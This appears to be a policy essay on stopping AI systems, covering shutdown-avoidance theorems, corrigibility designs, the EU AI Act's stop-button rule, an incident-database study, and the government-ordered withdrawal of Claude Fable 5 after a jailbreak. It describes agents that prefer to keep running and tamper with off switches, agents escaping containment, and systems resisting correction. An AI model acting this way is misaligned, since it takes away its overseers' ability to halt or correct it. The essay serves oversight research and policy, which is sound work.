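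Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it ranks a short run with three facts exactly equal to a long run with two. It must then prefer a short run with four facts to that long run, and that long run to a short run with two facts. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so there are at most six ties. In at least 30 of the pairs, the agent has a preference about how long it runs, and by the first theorem it will act on that preference if it can.

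These results depend less on good intentions than the off-switch game does, because they apply to an agent with any goal that satisfies the assumptions. They also suggest a trade-off with usefulness. Companies want agents that notice small differences in outcomes and work patiently towards distant ones, and these qualities give an agent a reason to interfere.

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems leave out the human's request. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down once a person asks it to. It might do so because the request is a sign of danger, as in the off-switch game, or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. An agent that minds disobeying also violates the first theorem's assumption that tampering with the button doesn't matter to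 it.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but he doubts that anyone could become confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because engineers can predict so little about what training produces. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

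Thorstad makes a related criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who found that agents would be likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Their theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad argues that models generalise better than this. For example, he says a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

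Thorstad seems right that none of these theorems shows that a catastrophe is likely. But a company that wants assurance about its agent has to establish which of Thornley's assumptions the agent violates, and that it will still do so after the next round of training. A generally obedient record in tests is encouraging, but the agent had little reason to disobey in those tests.

### Giving the machine no preference about how long it runs

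One of the older proposals is to give the machine as much reward for shutting down as it could have expected from continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how easily a simple version of this fails. The machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but it will get rid of the button if it has a slightly better use for the parts. The shutdown reward also gives it no reason to build shutdown into any subagents it creates.

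Thornley is exploring a way around his second theorem by giving up completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and a musician may still be undecided after the law firm adds £10 to its offer, whereas someone who valued the two careers exactly equally would now choose law. An agent's preferences could be incomplete in the same way. It would prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

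Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves around collecting coins and can press a button to extend the game. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose randomly between the possible game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as they could within each. Choosing randomly forfeits many coins when a longer game is worth much more. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

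The loss would matter less where people decide how long an agent runs, since they could choose the longer run. It would matter more for a robot that has to maintain itself, because an agent with no preference between a long run and a short one may not recharge its battery. Success with coins on a grid is also far from showing that the approach would work for an agent that runs a company's software.

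People's incomplete preferences also matter. AI companies often train models on people's choices between two answers, and usually require them to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently the next time. In the earlier example, this raises her apparent error rate $e$ and weakens the machine's reason to defer to her. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the false impression, but the machine would then learn less about their preferences from each answer.

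### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A designer could instead reward the machine for obeying a stop command. But with ordinary utilities, any finite reward can be too small. If obeying is worth 1,000 and finishing the task is worth 1,001, the machine finishes the task. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the stop command. It considers the task only to choose between options that comply equally well, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience.

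Stopping has to take priority only after the human gives the command, because a machine that always valued being off above everything else would switch itself off at once. Benavoli and colleagues show that this rule solves the shutdown problem in theory, but they warn that it would be hard for a machine to learn from data about people's preferences. Present-day models learn much of their behaviour from such data.

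Giving the command absolute priority also causes problems in practice. If a machine must never trade obedience for anything else, even a tiny chance of failing to comply outweighs any benefit from the task, and a cautious machine might spend all its effort on reducing that chance. Prioritizing the command is dangerous if the machine can't tell who gave it, as with the agent that obeyed a stranger who had taken its owner's display name. A machine that stops instantly in the middle of a bank transfer or surgery may also do more harm than one that takes a minute to reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm and people can inspect it.

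*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent, so a machine can have either without the other. The paper's design secures both if the humans are at least mildly vigilant. This requirement is modest, but a clerk who approves everything wouldn't meet it.

Perez finds that engineers have made progress on the problem of machines resisting interruption but have no robust solution yet. Until they have one, companies have good reason to keep the switch where the machine can't reach it. Thornley's theorems concern only agents that can influence the button, and an agent's preferences matter much less if staff can revoke its credentials through a system it has no access to. Each new model may be able to reach more than the last, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain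 them. Companies therefore have to check that the switch is still out of reach of each new model.

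## The European stop-button rule and the record of what stopped harmful systems

In most countries, companies decide whether an AI system needs an off switch. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have some means of being stopped. These include systems that are products, or safety components of products, that certain European safety laws already regulate, and systems intended for any of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

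### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. For example, a radiologist might oversee an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases up the queue. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, she must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. She must also remain aware of automation bias and be able to ignore, override or reverse the tool's recommendations.

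She must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For this tool, it might mean that the waiting scans return to their order of arrival, so that no patient is stuck in a stalled queue.

The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures should suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

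### Who builds the button and who presses it

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider of the scanning tool must build oversight measures into it where technically feasible, or specify measures for the hospital to take, and explain them in the instructions. Under Article 26, the hospital must monitor the tool, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use without undue delay and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

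Perez objects that these duties don't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the stop fails or comes too late. The objection is slightly overstated, since Article 26 does specify who must act and a reason for acting, but the reason is vague. One doctor may think that three missed bleeds justify suspending the tool, while a manager wants to wait for the provider's explanation, and the Act doesn't determine whose view prevails. The provider also knows more about the tool's weaknesses than either of them. Perez would give deployers access to the test records that providers already have to compile for regulators.

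No public authority controls the stop button. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A deadline of 15 working days may be tolerable for a biased recruitment tool, but it is far too long for an agent that will overwrite the last clean backup in half an hour, so stopping that agent depends on the deployer.

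### A rule from 2021 for the systems of 2027

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents came into wide use. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages. In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies will therefore not have to comply with Article 14 until more than six and a half years after the proposal. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about nineteenfold between the Council's approval and December 2027.

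Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible for it have clearly separate roles. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. After some improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system, unchanged, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An assessment in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how it behaved at the Journal.

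The assumption about roles is also doubtful. One company may build an agent on a second company's model and connect it to a third company's services, for a customer who rewrites the agent's instructions every week. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so the Act may not require a stop button for an agent that manages a firm's files.

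The duty to provide a stop should remain useful longer than much of the Act, because it applies whatever the system can do. The Act also makes providers collect data on how their systems perform in use, so its drafters expected some change. But a stop designed for one version may not fully halt the next, for example if the new version can pass work on to outside services.

### Can people do what the rule expects?

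In 2022 Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. As Perez summarises it, Green concluded that the policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a human check that people cannot perform. Green proposes that institutions first justify and evaluate an algorithm, then submit it to democratic review.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions, including that a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual, that a human and a machine together do better than either alone, and that explaining a system's output improves oversight. In one experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine,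 and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

The EDPS offers no legal interpretation, but its cases match what Article 14 asks of an overseer quite closely:

| Article 14 expects the overseer to | What happened in a case the EDPS describes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system | Boeing 737 MAX pilots had too little information and training on software that pushed the nose down, and struggled to override it before two fatal crashes |
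| Be aware of automation bias | 27 radiologists, experienced ones included, read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| Interpret its output | Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly lacked the training to interpret risk scores for domestic violence |
| Override its output | Advisers in Polish job centres could change how an algorithm classified a job seeker, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
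| Intervene in time | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |

A stop button would not have helped the Polish advisers, who already had a way to override the algorithm. It also would not have helped in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on welfare. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded the number they sent out. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first.

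These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, because the EDPS chose them as examples of failure. The EDPS still wants human oversight, as one safeguard among several, and says it depends on overseers having enough time, decent working conditions and no fear of punishment for overriding the machine.

Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. They propose spreading oversight over at least three layers. In the hospital, a radiologist would correct individual results, the developers would watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and compliance officers would enforce the rules. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time may never notice that the tool is getting slightly worse each month. The person who can notice may be unable to stop the tool, so the layers help only if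 somebody has arranged how warnings pass between them.

The Act's drafters knew about much of this. Article 14 names automation bias and requires oversight to be effective, so having a person present isn't enough. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, so a deployer whose manager forbade all overrides would probably be in breach. Green's criticism of earlier policies therefore doesn't fully apply to the Act.

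But the provider only has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, questions whether awareness is enough, since the bias also comes from a system's design and the setting in which people use it. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a court would have to decide, for example, whether a radiologist had been sufficiently aware of her own tendency to agree with the machine. The paper suggests that technical standards should draw on research into the bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

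The rule could still have force if regulators read "effectively" strictly. They could ask the hospital to show that its radiologists catch errors planted in the tool's output, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for coding agents. Nobody will know whether regulators will read the word this way until the duties apply.

### How Perez coded 1,400 incidents

To find out what stops harmful AI in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop his categories and had the other 1,400 coded. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

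Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. For every incident, each model read the same summary and up to eight reports, without seeing the other's answers. They agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, if anything, and in 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree even if they read carelessly. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

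$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The models agreed 80 percent of the time on what stopped the system, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement, so the models achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement on chance. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates. But kappa for what stopped the system had been 0.77 in his last pilot round, so his coding rules worked less well on the full set than in the pilot.

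Perez settled some disagreements himself and others by rules he had fixed in advance. When nothing else decided a case, he chose the answer that was worse for his own argument. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed the answer in five. The two models evidently make some of the same mistakes, which is also a concern when AI reviews AI-written code.

### What stopped the systems

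In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system:

| What stopped it | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

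The coding problems do not change the no-stop figure much. It is 82.6 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and that needed no further decision, and about 86 percent if the contested cases are coded the other way.

However, Perez's distinction between a stop and no stop is sometimes hard to follow. A shopping mall withdrew its patrol robots within days of one hitting a small child, and Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the fatal crash of 2018, when the harm was also complete.

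Four of the cases the EDPS describes also appear in Perez's data, and in three of them an institution eventually acted where the overseer had not. Uber suspended its tests, the US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX, and an Australian court set aside a Robodebt demand after the government had given up the method. Nothing stopped the fourth system, a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a lorry in 2016 and killed its driver.

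Built-in stops made up 32 of the 241 stops, or 13 percent. This low share doesn't show that stop buttons rarely work, because the database can miss cases where a button worked early enough to leave no harm to report. The database accepts near misses, but people are less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly averted. It is much less likely to miss court orders and product withdrawals, which usually follow a public scandal.

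The database contains only reported incidents, which favours recent and visible harms such as deepfakes over less visible failures inside companies. Nobody knows what share of all incidents it captures, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that four in five harmful AI systems keep running.

### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also asked what could have stopped each system, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a stop available and didn't use it, like the riders at Davis station. In another 126, the technology to stop the system did not exist. In the remaining 506, there was a practical way to stop the system, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use.

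One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. However, the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and let judges keep using COMPAS within limits, so the case could equally be described as one where a stop was available but not used. The two models disagreed about this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents.

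The balance between law and technology changes with the system's autonomy and the kind of harm:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |
| Physical harm, any system | 13 | 51 |

For agentic systems, the technology was missing six times as often as the authority. This is consistent with the difficulty of building a switch that an agent can't get around, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because few of the cases involved software agents. Perez counts as agentic any system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots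 and only six involved software agents. A car that doesn't see a lorry needs better sensors and a faster reaction, which is little guide to halting an agent that is spending a company's money. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance, and the coders were least reliable in judging autonomy and type of harm.

Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The record ends in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging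 Face.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing legal authority. He reasoned that victims mainly lack a remedy that works across borders and a law requiring platforms to remove the material. But he also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, and someone who gives that more weight would classify many of these cases as technical.

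Perez tested this by reversing the 78 cases that the rule had settled after the models disagreed. Coding those as technical reduces the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. But the rule's influence was wider, since both models cited it among their reasons in 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal. Excluding those 249 leaves 257 cases that lacked legal authority and 126 that lacked technology, a legal share of 67 percent. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 41 percent and the main finding would reverse. This last calculation is extreme, since many deepfake victims really do lack a legal remedy, but it shows that the finding depends heavily on the rule's definition.

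Perez also designed the categories and settled the hard cases alone, and he argues in the same article for new laws on stopping AI. He registered his rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the full set, which limits how much he could steer the result. But by then both models had finished coding, and he had seen some of their disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. The most useful check would be a second team of human coders using a different rule for deepfakes.

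The better-supported finding is that different harms need different kinds of stop. Article 14 requires companies to build in a technical means of stopping a system, which is what the physical cases most often lacked, although Europe regulates road vehicles mainly through separate laws. A stop button does much less for someone whose face appears in a deepfake, because switching off the program that made it leaves every copy online.

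### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible:

| Law | Who can or must act | What the stop affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The overseer, deployer or provider; authorities can order withdrawal from the market | The running system and its sale |
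| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025) | The developer and provider after a serious incident; a state agency when necessary | The running system and its sale |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister, after finding a violation | The operator's service |
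| China's generative AI rules (2023) | The provider, for illegal content; regulators | The content or the service |
| China's rules on human-like AI (2026) | The provider, on a major security threat; regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider, within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled the labelling of AI content | That customer's use |

The count slightly understates how common binding stops are, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that closely resemble each other. If those thirteen counted as one, the share with a binding stop would be seven in 28, still only a quarter. An American bill that would let the government order a shutdown has not become law.

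Only the first three laws in the table let anyone stop a system while it is running. Vietnam's law divides the work most clearly, since the company has to act after a serious incident and the state can step in without waiting for the company to fail. Korea's allows an agency to act before anyone is hurt, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But every central agency holds this power and no organisation exists to exercise it, so Perez doubts it would work in an emergency.

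All three treat the system as something people can stop in one place. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath them and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If a bank's supplier stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out payments that the model has already requested. If the bank shuts down the program, someone may start it again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that show which payments went out.

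None of the forty instruments provides for stopping an agent in several of these places at once or sets the order for doing so. China's rules on human-like AI do require a provider that stops its service over a security threat to keep the relevant records. No instrument specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart or what evidence they would need.

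## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the bill for an American shutdown power

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all users because of an order from the US government. Fable 5 was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Perez points out that no American statute specifies who may halt an AI system, so the government used its export powers. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would create a shutdown power.

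### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered it instead.

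A week earlier, the president had ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable 5 release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent officials a report by its researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The rest happened within a day:

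| Eastern Time, 12 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the written order |
| 9:59 p.m. | One user who was testing his access every minute lost it |

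That user was Willison (2026), a software developer whose script kept sending the model a greeting. One greeting got a normal reply, but the next, a minute later, got an error message that recommended an older model, Opus 4.8.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them everywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after about 18 days.

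### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials explained themselves mostly in anonymous remarks to reporters. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken seriously the request to fix the problem. The White House also told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had earlier given access to Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to the company replied that the entity was a global telecoms firm and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened.

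Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said none had to.

Anthropic made two main objections. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Its second argument was that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law.

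Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the company's first statement had left out. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, thought that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, which also ran the comparison with other models. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether that evaluation contained something worse.

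The complaint about recklessness concerns the company's manner. A dismissive manner may justify watching a company more closely, but it doesn't show that the company's model is dangerous.

### A working switch without an agreed rule

Of Perez's four questions, the technical one had the clearest answer. Anthropic could stop the model, and for Willison the change took no more than a minute. But Anthropic could not shut out foreigners alone, so an order that covered only them led it to shut out everyone.

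The government's authority was much less certain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter used the second power to restrict foreigners from every country, including allies.

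Both powers concern exports, so the department also had to treat using the model as exporting it. Export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

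Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access might still leak the technology, because a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain, which seems fair.

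AI companies also had no common scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak, so officials could see Amazon's report as a national emergency while Anthropic saw it as routine work. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale could shorten the next dispute, but it would be used to judge the same companies that are drafting it, and it doesn't establish who decides when they and the government disagree.

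Amazon's researchers got a hearing within hours, while Anthropic's replies did not prevent the order. The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Kessler pointed to them when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the risk. Anthropic says those testers have since found its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

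In practice the government had the final say, because Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. The court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and sued on 23 June. The order also influenced companies that never received one. OpenAI protested but delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

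The restart, a step that the laws in Perez's survey neglect, was negotiated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems, according to a letter that DW describes. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The model came back in stages with this correction, but nobody had written down the steps for a restart beforehand.

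### Hosted models and published models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it had never given out copies of the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and users only send questions and receive answers. If the servers stop accepting questions, outside users lose access to the model.

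Some developers publish their models' weights instead, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. The developer can delete the download page, but the copies keep working, and an order to the developer doesn't apply to the people who hold them. Published models are also harder to correct. Anthropic applied its new classifier to every Fable 5 user on the same day, but someone who runs a published model can leave out any classifier the developer recommends.

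This limits what the June order could have achieved. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5's findings in Anthropic's tests. It comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its leading models. If the tests are right, an attacker who wanted the help described in Amazon's report didn't need Fable 5. The order makes more sense if officials feared that the jailbreak could be extended to Mythos 5's much stronger abilities, as Fox Business' sources suggested. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any of those abilities.

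Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't stop the agents that use it. An agent's program may switch to another model when its first choice is unavailable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warned readers to check for this. An agent that was overwriting customer records could have continued with Opus 4.8 until the business running it revoked the agent's access.

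### What the stop cost users

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost it without notice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout unprecedented and deeply jarring for developers and other early users. Connections broke for businesses that had built the model into their software, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that called it, reroute the work and check whether their contracts and data rules allowed the substitute. Anthropic's foreign employees kept their jobs but lost models that many of them needed for work. Mythos 5's users lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Those that defend critical infrastructure waited two weeks to get it back, so the stop may have slightly increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

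Some of the cost outlasted the stop. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old one did.

These accounts describe disruption without putting a price on it, but a simple model shows what a price would be compared with. Suppose a stop costs users $c$ a day and lasts $t$ days. If the danger is real, with probability $q$, it would cause harm $L$, of which the stop prevents a share $r$. The stop is worth its cost when

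$$q\,r\,L > c\,t.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stop costs \$10 million a day, the harm would be \$1 billion, and the chance that the danger is real ($q$) is 5 percent. If the stop would prevent all of the harm, it is worth up to \$50 million, which justifies five days. If attackers could get nine-tenths of the same help from other models, $r$ is 0.1 and only half a day is justified. An 18-day stop costs \$180 million, so it is justified only if $q \times r$ is above 18 percent.

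A short stop can therefore be reasonable on weak evidence, particularly if officials use the time to investigate, but each further day needs better evidence. So a demand to take Fable 5 down for a weekend is easier to defend than an open-ended order that gave no details. An order that expired after a few days unless the government produced its evidence would rightly have put the burden of proof on the government.

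### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than \$100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

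These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off users or particular patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' press release also lists the ability to slow the system down, but the draft text only requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider mandating that, along with other graduated measures such as disabling one capability or moving essential services to an older model. The department would issue its rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year.

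A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. These incidents include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes \$100 million of damage.

The Homeland Security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before determining that an incident had occurred, and could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order because the department would have no access to the servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators find out what went wrong.

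The maximum penalty is \$2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and \$20 million for each day a company defies an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about \$1.4 million a day from its models, so \$20 million a day would be a serious expense. A company earning \$50 billion a year would take in about \$137 million a day and could afford to keep a disputed model running while it contested the order.

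### Would the bill have covered the events that prompted it?

In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to two events: the awkward use of export law against Fable 5 and the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's text does not fit either event very well.

Most of the bill's triggers concern a system acting against its developer's intentions, whereas the problem with Fable 5 was a person getting past its safeguards. An official could argue that a jailbroken model also acts against its developer's intentions, but the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from covered incidents, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing. There had also been no deaths or large losses.

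The revenue test might also have excluded Fable 5, which was three days old and had earned nothing in the previous year. If the \$500 million has to come from a single model, every new model would be exempt from the emergency power until the calendar year after it had earned that much, which can't be what the sponsors want. The problem disappears if revenue from all of a company's large models counts together, and the bill should say so explicitly.

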